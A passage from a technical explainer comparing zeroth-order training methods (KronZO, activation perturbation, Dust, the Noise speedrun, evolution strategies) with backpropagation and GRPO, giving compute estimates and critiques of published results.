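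Training with 20 perturbations took twelve times as long as backpropagation and nearly matched its loss, but neither model had learned much. At a loss of 8.02, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 3,000. Plain SGD is again a likely reason for the poor results. Ma and colleagues compared zeroth-order pretraining with AdamW instead of SGD, and on the same budget AdamW converged while the zeroth-order run stalled early.

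The Llama study also tested a smaller problem. It reset the last feed-forward block, which has about 400,000 weights, to random values and trained only that block, freezing the rest of the model. In this test, enough perturbations did match the exact gradient, which fits the theory that the difficulty grows with the number of trainable weights. But backpropagation had already trained the frozen layers, so the test was closer to fine-tuning than to pretraining.

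After studying gradient spectra, Allaire, Le Digabel and colleagues built KronZO, a method that pretrains GPT-2 Small, a transformer with about 124 million weights. It builds each perturbation as a Kronecker product of two small matrices, replacing each entry of the first with a copy of the second multiplied by that entry. For example, a 24 × 48 matrix and a 32 × 48 matrix produce a 768 × 2,304 perturbation from 2,688 random numbers instead of 1.8 million. Unlike the product of two thin matrices, the result can have full rank. KronZO also tests each step and keeps only those classed as informative.

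KronZO reached a much lower training loss than earlier zeroth-order methods and used less memory, but Allaire and colleagues report that it still trails methods with exact gradients. The Kronecker structure reduces storage but not the number of measurements needed. Each perturbation's entries can be rearranged into a rank-one matrix, so the calculation for EGGROLL's perturbations applies too. With Gaussian factors of the sizes above, the average squared length of the estimate is 0.3% larger than with full-rank noise. Any improvement in learning must come from another part of the method, such as the choice of which steps to keep.

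### Recurrent models with up to a billion weights

The most favourable published comparison comes from Chaubard and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization*. They trained recurrent networks with up to 1.1 billion weights on Penn Treebank, a small text collection, and concluded that perturbation matches or beats backpropagation. Their validation losses, in nats per character, were:

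| Weights | Backpropagation | 96 perturbations | 512 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.42 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| 1 million | 2.40 | 2.51 | 2.50 |
| 10 million | 2.84 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| 100 million | did not fit | 2.58 | 2.47 |

Perturbation did well here, but the task is a weak test of a large model. Every training sequence was ten characters long, and the best result came from the smallest network. At 10 million weights, backpropagation did worse because it overfitted, so the noise in the perturbation estimates may have helped by regularising the training. A smaller learning rate or early stopping might have had the same effect.

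Backpropagation itself also seems unlikely to explain why the 100-million-weight model did not fit in the GPU's memory. The model's weights, gradients and Adam averages take about 1.6 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic, and the GPU had 46 gigabytes. Chaubard and Kochenderfer say the model did not fit even with checkpointing and one sequence at a time, which suggests a problem with the software.

Their headline figure of up to 19 times faster convergence is measured in training steps, and comes from a test in which networks with an external memory had to memorise a single batch. With 512 perturbations, each step takes 1,024 forward passes, compared with the equivalent of about three for backpropagation. Even with 19 times fewer steps, perturbation therefore took about 18 times as much compute as backpropagation. For networks with 270 million weights, it needed half as many steps as backpropagation,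 and so took about 170 times as much compute.

Measured times show a similar gap. For a language model with a million weights, one training step on a single GPU took 31.1 seconds with 512 perturbations and 0.17 seconds with backpropagation. Chaubard and Kochenderfer list 0.29 seconds for the same perturbation step on eight GPUs, a 107-fold speedup that parallelism alone cannot explain.

### Backpropagating through part of the model

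Some methods use exact derivatives where they are cheap and perturbation elsewhere. The output layer is the easiest place to start. If h is the vector entering that layer, p the predicted probabilities and y a vector with a one for the correct token and zeros elsewhere, the derivative of the loss for the output matrix is

(p − y) hᵀ

A forward pass produces every quantity in this formula, so no signal has to travel back through the network. Chaubard and colleagues use the formula to train SOMA's output layer, so the random search doesn't have to include that layer's weights.

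Kim's hybrid method trains the front 25% of a model's layers by backpropagation with AdamW and the remaining 75% with one perturbation per update and plain SGD. In tests on four architectures, it matched or improved on the validation perplexity of full backpropagation and used 28% to 43% less GPU memory, but ran at about 0.9 times the speed. The runs covered only the start of pretraining, about 20 million tokens in 20,000 steps.

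The perturbations probably contributed little. At the start of training, the estimates had an average cosine of 0.000 with the exact gradient. One perturbation worked better than several, and changing its size a hundredfold made little difference. Both results would be expected if the perturbed layers hardly learned. A run with those layers frozen at their random starting values would show how much of the result comes from the quarter of the model trained by backpropagation.

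Perturbing the front layers also uses compute inefficiently if they are nearest the input. The error signal must then pass back through all the other layers to reach them. From there, computing their exact weight derivatives takes only 2 more FLOPs per weight for each token, while a perturbation pair takes 4 and gives a single slope for all of those layers together. Skipping the exact derivatives saves memory for gradients and optimizer state, but applying each layer's gradient as soon as it is computed, with plain SGD, would save most of that memory too.

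Ma and colleagues compute the whole gradient by backpropagation and use perturbation to estimate curvature, where more noise is tolerable. They build on Sophia, an optimizer that divides a running average of the gradient by a running average of the estimated curvature for each weight, then clips large updates. They report that this coarse curvature information halves the number of steps needed to reach a given validation loss. A rough estimate can be enough because curvature only sets the step sizes, and Sophia averages it over many updates. Ma and colleagues estimate curvature from forward passes on inference servers that would otherwise be idle.

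## Does perturbing activations instead of weights close the gap?

Activation perturbation, or node perturbation, adds noise to a layer's outputs instead of its weights. A layer has far fewer outputs than weights, so this method has much less to estimate. In a large model, this makes the compute gap thousands of times smaller, but the gap is still large. Methods that have narrowed it further have done so mostly by using steps from backpropagation.

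### Estimating only the error signal

For a layer that computes y = Wx, the weight gradient is a sum over tokens:

∂L/∂W = Σₜ δₜxₜᵀ

Here xₜ is the layer's input for token t, and δₜ is the error signal at its output. The forward pass already computes xₜ, so only δₜ has to be estimated. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that means estimating 4,096 numbers per token, while perturbing the weights means estimating 16.8 million numbers, one for each weight.

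To estimate δₜ, the program draws a random vector aₜ, adds σaₜ to the output for some small σ, and measures how the loss changes. The slope it finds is aₜ·δₜ, and the estimate of the token's weight gradient is

(aₜ·δₜ) aₜxₜᵀ

If a layer has inputs x = (2, 1) and the error signal at its two outputs is δ = (3, −1), the true weight gradient has rows (6, 3) and (−2, −1). Perturbing the outputs along a = (1, 1) gives a slope of 2, so the estimated error signal is (2, 2) and both rows of the estimated gradient are (4, 2). Perturbing along a = (1, −1) gives a slope of 4, so the estimated error signal is (4, −4) and the rows are (8, 4) and (−8, −4). The average of the two estimates equals the true gradient, so two measurements were enough for four weights.

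With Gaussian noise, the relative squared error of one estimate is the number of unknowns plus one, as it was for weights. Multiplying the estimate by the known input doesn't change this error. For the layer of width 4,096, perturbing activations therefore reduces the error from 16.8 million to 4,097, a factor roughly equal to the number of inputs.

### Evidence from small networks

*Learning Curves for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Linear Feedforward Networks* (Werfel, Xie and Seung, 2003) found the same factor when comparing three ways to train a single linear layer, each at its best learning rate. Node perturbation was slower than gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of outputs. Weight perturbation was slower than node perturbation by a factor equal to the number of inputs.

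In *How to Guess a Gradient*, Singhal, Cheung and colleagues (2023) measured the difference in a nonlinear network with six layers of width 1,024. They trained it by backpropagation to classify small photographs, and after each pass through the data they compared several kinds of guess with the exact gradient. They also tried several step sizes along each guess and along the exact gradient, and compared how much a single step lowered the loss.

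| Method | Average cosine with the gradient | Progress of one step, relative to backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction in the weights | 0.0003 | 0.000001 |
| Activation perturbation | 0.016 | 0.0007 |
| Random mixtures of activations | 0.025 | 0.0034 |
| Activation noise multiplied by the next layer's weights | 0.030 | 0.0017 |
| Noise added one layer later and backpropagated | 0.034 | 0.0027 |

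The cosine for weight directions matches the theoretical prediction of 0.8/√d, which is about 0.0003 for the network's roughly seven or eight million weights. The same formula gives about 0.01 for its five or six thousand outputs, close to the 0.016 measured for activations. One step of activation perturbation made nearly 700 times as much progress as a step along a random weight direction, but it would still take about 1,400 activation perturbation steps to match one step of backpropagation.

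The last three methods in the table use more of the network's structure. For example, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the next layer's weights before it reaches a layer, and those weights often pass on little in most directions. Multiplying the guesses by the same weights therefore avoids many directions where the gradient is small. This makes a single guess more accurate but also biased, so averaging more guesses no longer converges to the exact gradient.

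Singhal and colleagues trained their networks for 1,000 passes through each dataset because the methods could be much slower than backpropagation. Surprisingly, training on the guesses made later gradients easier to guess, which took training accuracy above 95% on the photographs. But the gap in training accuracy was larger on harder datasets, and they say the methods are slower than checkpointed backpropagation and not ready for practical use.

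### A separate score for every token

A transformer processes thousands of tokens at once. If the program perturbs the activations at every token but measures only the total loss, the noise from all the tokens affects that one measurement. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the layer of width 4,096 has 8.4 million output values, compared with 16.8 million weights, so most of the advantage of perturbing activations could disappear.

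Language models avoid much of this problem because their loss is the sum of the losses for each predicted token. The program can compare each token's noise with the change in that token's own loss, so one forward pass yields thousands of measurements. Chaubard and colleagues similarly gave their experts separate losses, but this method doesn't require dividing the model into parts.

Without attention, each token's loss would depend only on its own noise. We could then reuse the formula for a batch in which every sequence has its own perturbation. Let N be the number of perturbed outputs per token, B the number of tokens, and s the gradient noise scale, now measured between tokens instead of sequences. If the inputs to all layers have similar lengths, the relative squared error is about

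(N + 2)(1 + s) / B

The number of outputs N has replaced the number of weights d. In a typical transformer with 24 layers of width 2,048, the matrices contain about 1.2 billion weights but produce only about 440,000 outputs per token, 2,700 times fewer. Under the equal-curvature assumption, the compute ratio falls from hundreds of millions to hundreds of thousands. A low effective rank would reduce it further, as it does for weight perturbation.

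Perturbing the layers one at a time doesn't improve this by itself. Each measurement is less noisy, but the program has to run a separate set for every layer, and the two effects cancel. Perturbing layers separately saves compute only if the program can reuse results from the layers below.

### How attention mixes the measurements

Attention lets noise added to one token's activations affect the losses of later tokens. A gradient estimate that ignores those later losses misses part of the error signal, but including them also brings in noise from other tokens.

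Suppose a text has two tokens and each token's output in some layer is a single number. Raising the first output by one unit lowers the first token's loss by 2 and, through attention, the second token's loss by 1, so the correct total reduction for the first output is 2 + 1 = 3. Raising the second output by one unit lowers the second token's loss by 3.

Now add noise a₁ and a₂ to the two outputs, each +1 or −1. The improvements are c₁ = 2a₁ and c₂ = a₁ + 3a₂. Let the reward for the first token's noise be c₁ + γc₂, where γ sets how much the later token counts. Multiplying the reward by a₁ gives the estimate:

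| γ | Estimate if a₁ = a₂ | Estimate if a₁ = −a₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

With γ = 0, the estimate never varies but is always too low. With γ = 1, it is right on average but is either twice the correct value or zero. In a long text, γ = 1 would add noise from thousands of other tokens. The best value depends on how many draws the program can average, because averaging removes noise but not bias.

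### How Dust works

In October 2026, Dahal, Mandal and colleagues at Q Labs pretrained transformers from random weights using activation perturbation in *Dust*. They describe Dust as the first zeroth-order method that can compete with backpropagation at this task. They call the perturbed tokens a virtual population because each token acts as a population member that the program never has to build.

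The fullest description of the steps outside the paper is 机器之心's *不用反向传播，也能预训练Transformer，Jeff Dean投的这家公司出成果了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. For most matrix layers, Dust runs the text once without noise and then again with independent Gaussian noise on each token's output. The reward for a token's noise is the improvement in that token's loss plus the improvements for later tokens, with weights that decay with γ. In its simplest form, this is

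rₜ = cₜ + γcₜ₊₁ + γ²cₜ₊₂ + …

Dust weights each noise vector by its reward and averages over many draws to estimate the error signal. It multiplies this estimate by the layer's input to get a weight gradient, which an ordinary optimizer such as SGD or Adam uses to update the weights.

Different types of layer get their noise in separate passes, so that their effects don't mix, and the program stores the noise-free results to avoid computing them again. Two parts of the network have their own rules:

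- Inside attention, Dust perturbs the queries, keys, values and gates, which determine how information moves between tokens. It measures how the output of attention changes and multiplies that change by the error signal it has already estimated for the output. It doesn't use the token losses directly here.
- At the final layer, Dust perturbs the stored scores for each possible next token and recomputes only the loss. A draw here takes little compute, so the population can be very large.

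A few scalars that control how the network mixes its layers still need weight perturbation, according to the Japanese summary *逆伝播なしでTransformerを学習する「Dust」は何を変えるのか* (technews, 2026). Dahal and colleagues also tuned the noise strength, the number of draws and the range of tokens that share credit, with different values for different layers.

The attention rule already contains a step of the chain rule. Like backpropagation, Dust uses the error signal at the output of attention, but it measures how each internal value affects that output instead of deriving it. Because the program reruns only attention, the measurement takes less compute and contains less noise than one that reruns the whole network.

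### What Dust achieved

The experiments used models with 2 million to 243 million weights and up to 20 million tokens of web text. With plain SGD, Dust came close to backpropagation as the population grew, and Dahal and colleagues report that it beat backpropagation in several settings. 机器之心 points out that some of those results come from fitted curves rather than completed runs.

SGD is a weak baseline for transformers, as the earlier pretraining experiments showed. In the standard test that Q Labs later published, with 37.7 million weights and 10 million tokens, Dust with AdamW reached a validation loss of 4.167, while backpropagation with Adam reached 3.769. This difference means that the model trained by backpropagation gives the correct next token about 1.5 times as much probability as the Dust model does, on a geometric average.

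机器之心 reports that SOTAAZ Lab mostly reproduced the SGD comparison but found only a small difference between the methods. With a better optimizer or several passes over the same data, backpropagation was clearly ahead and needed far less compute.

Dust's advantage over weight perturbation is better established. With 64 draws, it did better than a transformer version of EGGROLL with 16,384 population members, so it needed at least 256 times fewer samples. Dahal and colleagues estimate that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times more efficient for training on a million tokens or more. This figure is an extrapolation, but it is plausible because, by the count above, the ratio of weights to outputs in a standard transformer is about 1.3 times its width, or about 700 at a width of 512 and 2,700 at 2,048.

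### Do larger models need smaller populations?

The largest model beat one with 1/120 as many weights at most population sizes. Dahal and colleagues conclude that larger models are often more population-efficient, contrary to the usual view of zeroth-order methods. The small model soon stopped improving as the population grew, while larger ones kept improving, according to 杨 (2026) in *抛弃反向传播也能预训练大模型，Q Labs 发布 Dust 零阶优化算法*.

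The number of weights grows with the square of the width, but the number of outputs, which activation perturbation perturbs, grows only in proportion to the width. At the same depth, a model with 120 times as many weights has only about 11 times as many outputs. Larger models also learn more from each token when trained by backpropagation, and that advantage can outweigh some extra noise.

The comparison uses final losses, so it doesn't show that gradient estimates become more accurate in larger models. It also doesn't hold compute constant, because each draw takes about 120 times as much compute in the largest model as in the smallest. A larger model may reach a given loss with fewer draws and still use more FLOPs.

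Dahal and colleagues compared Dust's estimates directly with exact gradients. The two aligned more closely as the population grew, and they remained well aligned in models that had trained on up to a billion tokens. This suggests that Dust's estimates don't become unreliable later in training. But the longest Dust run used only 20 million tokens, so those models must have been trained with another method, presumably backpropagation.

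### How much compute Dust needs

One draw takes at least one forward pass, and an exact gradient takes as much compute as three forward passes. If each draw runs the whole network, 64 draws take at least 21 times as much compute as backpropagation. Dust uses separate passes for different types of layer, which raises this figure, though storing earlier results lowers it. The runs that came closest to backpropagation used large populations.

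The published training time gives another estimate. Dust with AdamW took 1.76 hours in the standard test. For the same model and data, backpropagation needs

6 × 37.7 million × 10 million = 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs

which is about 6 seconds on the example GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second. Small models use a GPU poorly, so a real run might take a minute. On that basis Dust took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as backpropagation on one GPU, and the ratio in GPU-hours is higher if Dust used several. It also ended with a higher loss, so this understates the cost of matching backpropagation with Adam. By its makers' own account, Dust would have to become several orders of magnitude cheaper before it could replace backpropagation.

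Comparing methods by training tokens leaves out this extra compute, because a text counts the same whether a method runs it many times or runs it forward and backward once.

Dust's losses are high partly because it trained on little data, which limited backpropagation too. The 37.7-million-weight model trained on about one token for every four weights, and the largest model on at most one for every twelve. A common budget is 20 tokens per weight. Comparisons this early in training are weak evidence of how the methods would rank after a full run. A model can lower its loss a lot at first by learning which words are common, and a rough gradient may be good enough for that.

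### A speedrun without a backward pass

Soon after the paper, Q Labs set up a public contest that does measure time. *Noise* (2026) fixes the model, the training data and the validation set from the 10-million-token test. Entrants may change the learning algorithm, including the optimizer, the batch size and how they use forward passes. They may not use forward- or reverse-mode automatic differentiation or write a backward pass by hand, and may go through the data only once. One track rewards the lowest validation loss, and the other the shortest time to a loss of 4.2.

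The time to reach 4.2 fell from 1.76 hours to 1.6 seconds in ten days, a speedup of about 4,000 times. The lowest loss fell too:

| Method | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Dust with AdamW | 4.167 |
| Backpropagation with Adam | 3.769 |
| Best entry without a backward pass after ten days | 3.676 |

The best entry used a newer optimizer than Adam. Q Labs says that backpropagation with the same optimizer is still ahead, so the entry's win over backpropagation with Adam does not mean that estimated gradients are better than exact ones.

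Besides improving the estimates, entrants sped up training by adding a new optimizer, writing faster GPU programs, averaging the weights at the end of training and dividing the work among several GPUs. The contest page lists no time for backpropagation, but the FLOP count allows a rough comparison. Eight GPUs at the speed assumed above would need about 0.7 seconds of arithmetic to train on all 10 million tokens by backpropagation. Reaching a loss of 4.2 should take only part of the dataset, because training with Adam ends well below that loss. The record of 1.6 seconds is therefore probably still slower than a well-tuned backpropagation run on the same hardware, but perhaps only by a small factor, whereas Dust was slower by a factor of hundreds.

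### Replacing random draws with a complete set

The largest jump on both tracks came from an entry called Boost → Cut, which replaced Dust's random noise with a Hadamard cycle. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to each other. The smallest useful one has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the two vectors that recovered the exact gradient in the two-output example at the start of this section. To double its size, one writes four copies of the matrix in a square and flips all the signs in the bottom right copy:

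| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose a layer has m outputs, and the program measures the slope sⱼ along each of the m rows hⱼ. The error signal is then

δ = (1/m) Σⱼ sⱼhⱼ

This is exact for small σ. With m independent random draws instead, the cosine would be only 0.71. Reaching a relative squared error of 1% would take about 100m draws, compared with m for the full cycle.

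Orthogonal directions hardly help with weight perturbation, but a layer in a small model has only hundreds or a few thousand outputs, so perturbing its activations along a full set of orthogonal directions is feasible.

Attention still mixes the measurements, so Boost → Cut freezes it at its noise-free values. The noise at one token then can't reach the others, and the program can measure every token in parallel. This is like setting γ to zero in the two-token example, and it misses each token's effect on later predictions. Other entrants then recovered part of this effect by separately measuring some of the routes through attention. One addition, which probes the effect on future tokens, brought the lowest loss below that of backpropagation with Adam.

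### Measurement in place of the chain rule

Another entry saves compute by measuring credit only once, at the top of the network, and giving the same result to every block below. Q Labs calls this identity-path credit. It works because each block of a transformer adds its output to the vector it received. If J is the matrix of derivatives of a block's output with respect to its input, the chain rule gives the error signal below the block as

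δ(below) = δ(above) + Jᵀδ(above)

Identity-path credit keeps δ(above) and drops the term with J. This removes the compute-heavy part of the backward pass, and the approximation is good if each block changes its input only slightly.

At the top of the network, the line between measurement and differentiation almost disappears. Let U be the output matrix, and let p and y again stand for the predicted probabilities and the correct token. The exact error signal for the vector entering the output layer is

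Uᵀ(p − y)

Computing this product would presumably count as a hand-written backward pass, which the rules forbid. They do allow measuring the loss along all m rows of a Hadamard matrix, which gives the same vector apart from a small error due to the size of σ.

The measurement need not take much more compute than the forbidden exact product. If all tokens use the same row hⱼ, the program can compute Uhⱼ once and add it to every token's scores. Each token then needs a few operations for every pair of a row and a possible next token, while the exact product takes two. In lower layers, a perturbation passes through nonlinear functions that differ from token to token, so the program has to rerun all the layers above the perturbed one for each row. At a width of 512, a full cycle for one layer near the bottom would take about as much compute as 170 exact gradients. Giving the top layer's result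 to every block therefore saves a lot of compute.

Dust is still a form of random search, although it finds each weight gradient from a known input and uses a chain-rule step inside attention. Boost → Cut no longer needs random directions or a population. It applies finite differences to the activations, in rotated coordinates, and needs only m measurements per layer because it uses information about how the layers are connected. The more of this information a method uses, the less it can treat the network as a black box, and the ability to do that was the original appeal of zeroth-order training.

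This also weakens the argument that more compute could take such methods past backpropagation. Dahal and colleagues draw a parallel with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing itself and eventually overtook a version trained on human games. They suggest that differentiability, like those human games, could be a shortcut that helps when compute is scarce but becomes limiting later. But in their measurements, Dust's estimates move closer to the exact gradient as the population grows. If a method uses its extra compute to approximate backpropagation's gradient, it will tend toward the same updates and results. To do better, it would need to use information the gradient leaves out, such as how the loss changes over larger distances. The current comparisons don't separate the effect of such information from the effects of tuning and noise.

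Q Labs says most of the records refine the previous record on one small model, and that scaling up will take more fundamental changes. A full Hadamard cycle needs eight times as many measurements at a width of 4,096 as at 512, and freezing attention may hurt performance more when the model has to use long texts. The contest's next stage raises the training data from 10 million to 30 million tokens, which is still less than one token per weight.

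## Does the comparison change when the model is trained on rewards?

The gap is much smaller when the model is trained on rewards. On several reasoning tasks, evolution strategies (ES) have matched or beaten the standard gradient-based methods at similar compute, with populations of only about 30. This is partly because fine-tuning has low effective rank. Backpropagation also loses some of its advantage, because it no longer computes the exact gradient of the quantity being optimised.

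### Why the exact gradient is out of reach

When a model is trained on rewards, it writes a whole answer and a program scores it, for example 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. A tiny change to the weights changes these probabilities smoothly, but each drawn token either stays the same or switches to a different one, so the chain rule can't carry a gradient from the score back through the draw. The average score over all possible answers does have a gradient, but there are far too many answers to compute it exactly.

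Policy-gradient methods estimate that gradient from sampled answers:

ĝ = (R − b) ∇log p(answer)

Here R is the score, b is a baseline such as the average score, and p is the probability the model gave to the answer. Backpropagation computes ∇log p exactly, but the estimate still depends on which answer the model sampled.

Suppose a model has one weight w and answers correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is currently 0.1. The average score is p, and its slope with respect to w is p(1 − p) = 0.09. With no baseline, a correct answer gives a slope estimate of 0.9 and a wrong one gives 0. These estimates average 0.09, but the expected squared error of one estimate is 9 times the squared slope. Reducing that ratio to 1% requires averaging over 900 answers, even though the model has only one weight.

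GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. It then changes the weights to make above-average answers more likely, while limiting the size of each update. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that question. With eight answers that are each correct with probability 0.1, this happens at least 43% of the time. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict scores and uses its predictions as the baseline in place of the group's mean.

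### Answer length against the number of weights

Salimans and colleagues argued that ES has an advantage when a score depends on many actions. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, apply the argument to language models. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its T actions, which can be tokens or whole turns of a conversation. If the gradients for different actions are roughly uncorrelated, and each action has little effect on the score, the average squared length of one estimate is about

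policy gradient: Var(R) × T × U

ES: Var(R) × d/ε²

where U is the average squared length of the gradient for one action. The noise in a policy gradient therefore grows with the length of the answer, while the noise in ES grows with the number of weights.

The formulas alone don't favour ES. For 1.5 billion weights and ε = 0.001, d/ε² is 1.5 × 10¹⁵. With 1,000-token answers, the policy gradient would be equally noisy only if the gradient for a typical token had a norm of about 1.2 million, far larger than in ordinary training. ES can compete only because the effective rank is low. Longer answers can then favour ES, because they add noise to the policy gradient but not to the perturbation.

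Longer tasks still affect ES, and Zheng and colleagues don't claim otherwise. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes 77% of five-step tasks but only 46% of fifteen-step tasks. As success becomes rarer, the scores give less information about which perturbations are better.

Rewards also remove much of the benefit of mirrored pairs. The noise cancels well only when both networks in a pair read the same text. With rewards, they write new answers, which can diverge after a few tokens. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the ratio of the variance of the difference between the two scores to the variance of one score. This ratio would be about 2 if the scores were unrelated. It was 0.16 for film reviews with known labels and 1.99 for newly written mathematics answers, even when both networks used the same random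 seed. Most recent work on evolution strategies for reasoning instead uses one evaluation per perturbation and subtracts the population's mean score, which removes the shared baseline without a second run.

### What one update costs

ES only generates and scores answers, which takes about 2 FLOPs per weight for each token. GRPO also generates answers, then runs a forward and a backward pass on each one, which takes another 6. It usually also runs a frozen copy of the original model to keep the trained one from drifting too far, which adds 2 more. The total is 10, five times as much as for ES. Zheng and colleagues count 8 because they include only one forward pass through the trained model.

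In this example, a model with 1.5 billion weights writes 1,000-token answers to 200 questions. The times below assume the training pass runs at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, as in earlier examples, and that generation runs at a tenth of that speed because it produces one token at a time.

| Method | Answers per update | FLOPs for generation | FLOPs for training pass | Total FLOPs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
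| ES, 30 perturbations | 6,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | none | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 7.5 minutes |
| GRPO, 8 answers per question | 1,600 | 0.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 2.8 minutes |
| GRPO, 30 answers per question | 6,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.0 × 10¹⁶ | 10.5 minutes |

The comparison therefore depends on whether the experimenters hold the number of answers or the FLOPs equal. For the same number of answers, GRPO uses five times the FLOPs of ES but takes only 1.4 times as long. For roughly the same FLOPs, ES can score about four or five times as many answers as GRPO, but it may take longer to generate them.

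ES needs much less memory than GRPO or PPO. For a model with four billion weights, Zheng and colleagues list 8.4 gigabytes for ES, 58.9 for GRPO and 89.4 for PPO, which also has to train its second model. The ES figure is close to the size of the weights alone, so generating many answers at once would need more memory. The GRPO figure is for training all the weights, and training adapters instead would reduce it.

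### Evolution Strategies at Scale

Qiu and colleagues used ES to train all the weights of seven models on the Countdown arithmetic task. They used a population of 30, 200 training questions and 500 updates, with the same settings for every model. The perturbed models always chose the most probable token, so differences in score came only from the weights. If each perturbed model answered all 200 questions, a run took three million answers. These are the accuracies on 2,000 test questions, with the better of two group sizes for GRPO:

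| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 35.3% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

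All the methods scored the same number of answers, so GRPO used about five times as many FLOPs as ES. In most cases ES needed less than a fifth of the answers to match PPO's and GRPO's accuracy, which would take about 1/25 of GRPO's FLOPs.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-weight model to give short answers, using just two training questions. At similar rewards, the ES model stayed closer to the original model's behaviour. Without a strong penalty for drifting from the original model, some GRPO models learned to write short strings of nonsense symbols, which the ES models did not do even with no penalty.

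### How strong were the GRPO baselines?

The Countdown results depend heavily on GRPO runs that other researchers have since improved on. Qiu and colleagues tried four GRPO settings for each model, combining two learning rates with two strengths of the drift penalty. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), using the same ES code but a different GRPO implementation. For the one-billion-weight Llama model, their ES accuracy was 15.2%, close to the original 16.8%, but GRPO reached 37.6%, compared with at most 14.5% in the original study. For the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, ES reached 53.0% and GRPO 56.4%, compared with 37.3% and 14.8% originally.

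GRPO beat ES in seven of the eight comparisons that Abdi and colleagues ran across four mathematics and reasoning tasks, mostly by three or four points. They matched the batch size and the number of answers, so GRPO again had the advantage in FLOPs. They also report the best validation accuracy during each run, which raises the figures for both methods but can't explain why only GRPO improved on the Llama model. The original lead of ES was therefore probably due largely to poorly tuned baselines.

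*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) tuned both ES and GRPO on a Qwen3 model with four billion weights. After 100 updates, ES was slightly ahead of GRPO on Countdown, with 75.1% against 74.5%, but trailed by almost seven points on chemistry questions. After 300 updates, ES led on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points.

Researchers also disagree about how many answers ES needs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe it as less sample-efficient than gradient-based methods, although Yulu Gan worked on both that study and the one by Qiu and colleagues.

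### EGGROLL against GRPO

Sarkar and colleagues also compared EGGROLL with GRPO on Countdown, using RWKV-7, a recurrent language model with 1.5 billion weights. A transformer stores more data as each answer grows, while a recurrent model keeps a state of constant size, which lets a GPU hold many more answers at once. EGGROLL generated 1,024 answers in parallel on each GPU and made 618 updates, while GRPO generated 64 and made 915.

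If each update used one such batch, EGGROLL scored about 633,000 answers per GPU and GRPO about 59,000, so EGGROLL would have used about 11 times as many answers and twice as many FLOPs. Sarkar and colleagues describe EGGROLL as competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. The result supports ES as a way to use a GPU's capacity for generation, but not as a way to learn more from each answer. Using a recurrent model also helps, because a transformer would probably have room for fewer parallel answers.

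### Results at equal compute

Ba and colleagues matched FLOPs by giving ES 32 perturbations and GRPO eight answers per question. They used the count of 8 FLOPs for GRPO, so by the fuller count ES had about 20% less compute. They trained three models on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and a fourth on harder mathematics. For the fourth, they used an existing GRPO model instead of training one.

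They measured accuracy on a single answer, called Pass@1, and the share of questions with at least one correct answer among 32, called Pass@32. The first three rows average six tasks, and the last averages four mathematics tests:

| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 GRPO | Pass@1 ES | Pass@32 before | Pass@32 GRPO | Pass@32 ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
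| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO did better than ES for every model when only one answer counted. On GSM8K, GRPO raised the smallest model's accuracy by 7.8 points, compared with 2.9 for ES. ES slightly lowered the seven-billion-weight model's single-answer accuracy.

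ES scored higher than GRPO on Pass@32, where a question counts as solved if any of 32 answers is correct. GRPO concentrates probability on answers that already score well, which makes the model's answers less varied. But variety alone can also raise Pass@32. Two of the six tasks are multiple choice, and 32 random guesses among four options would include the right one more than 99.9% of the time. With the Llama model, ES still beat GRPO on three of the other four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.9 points.

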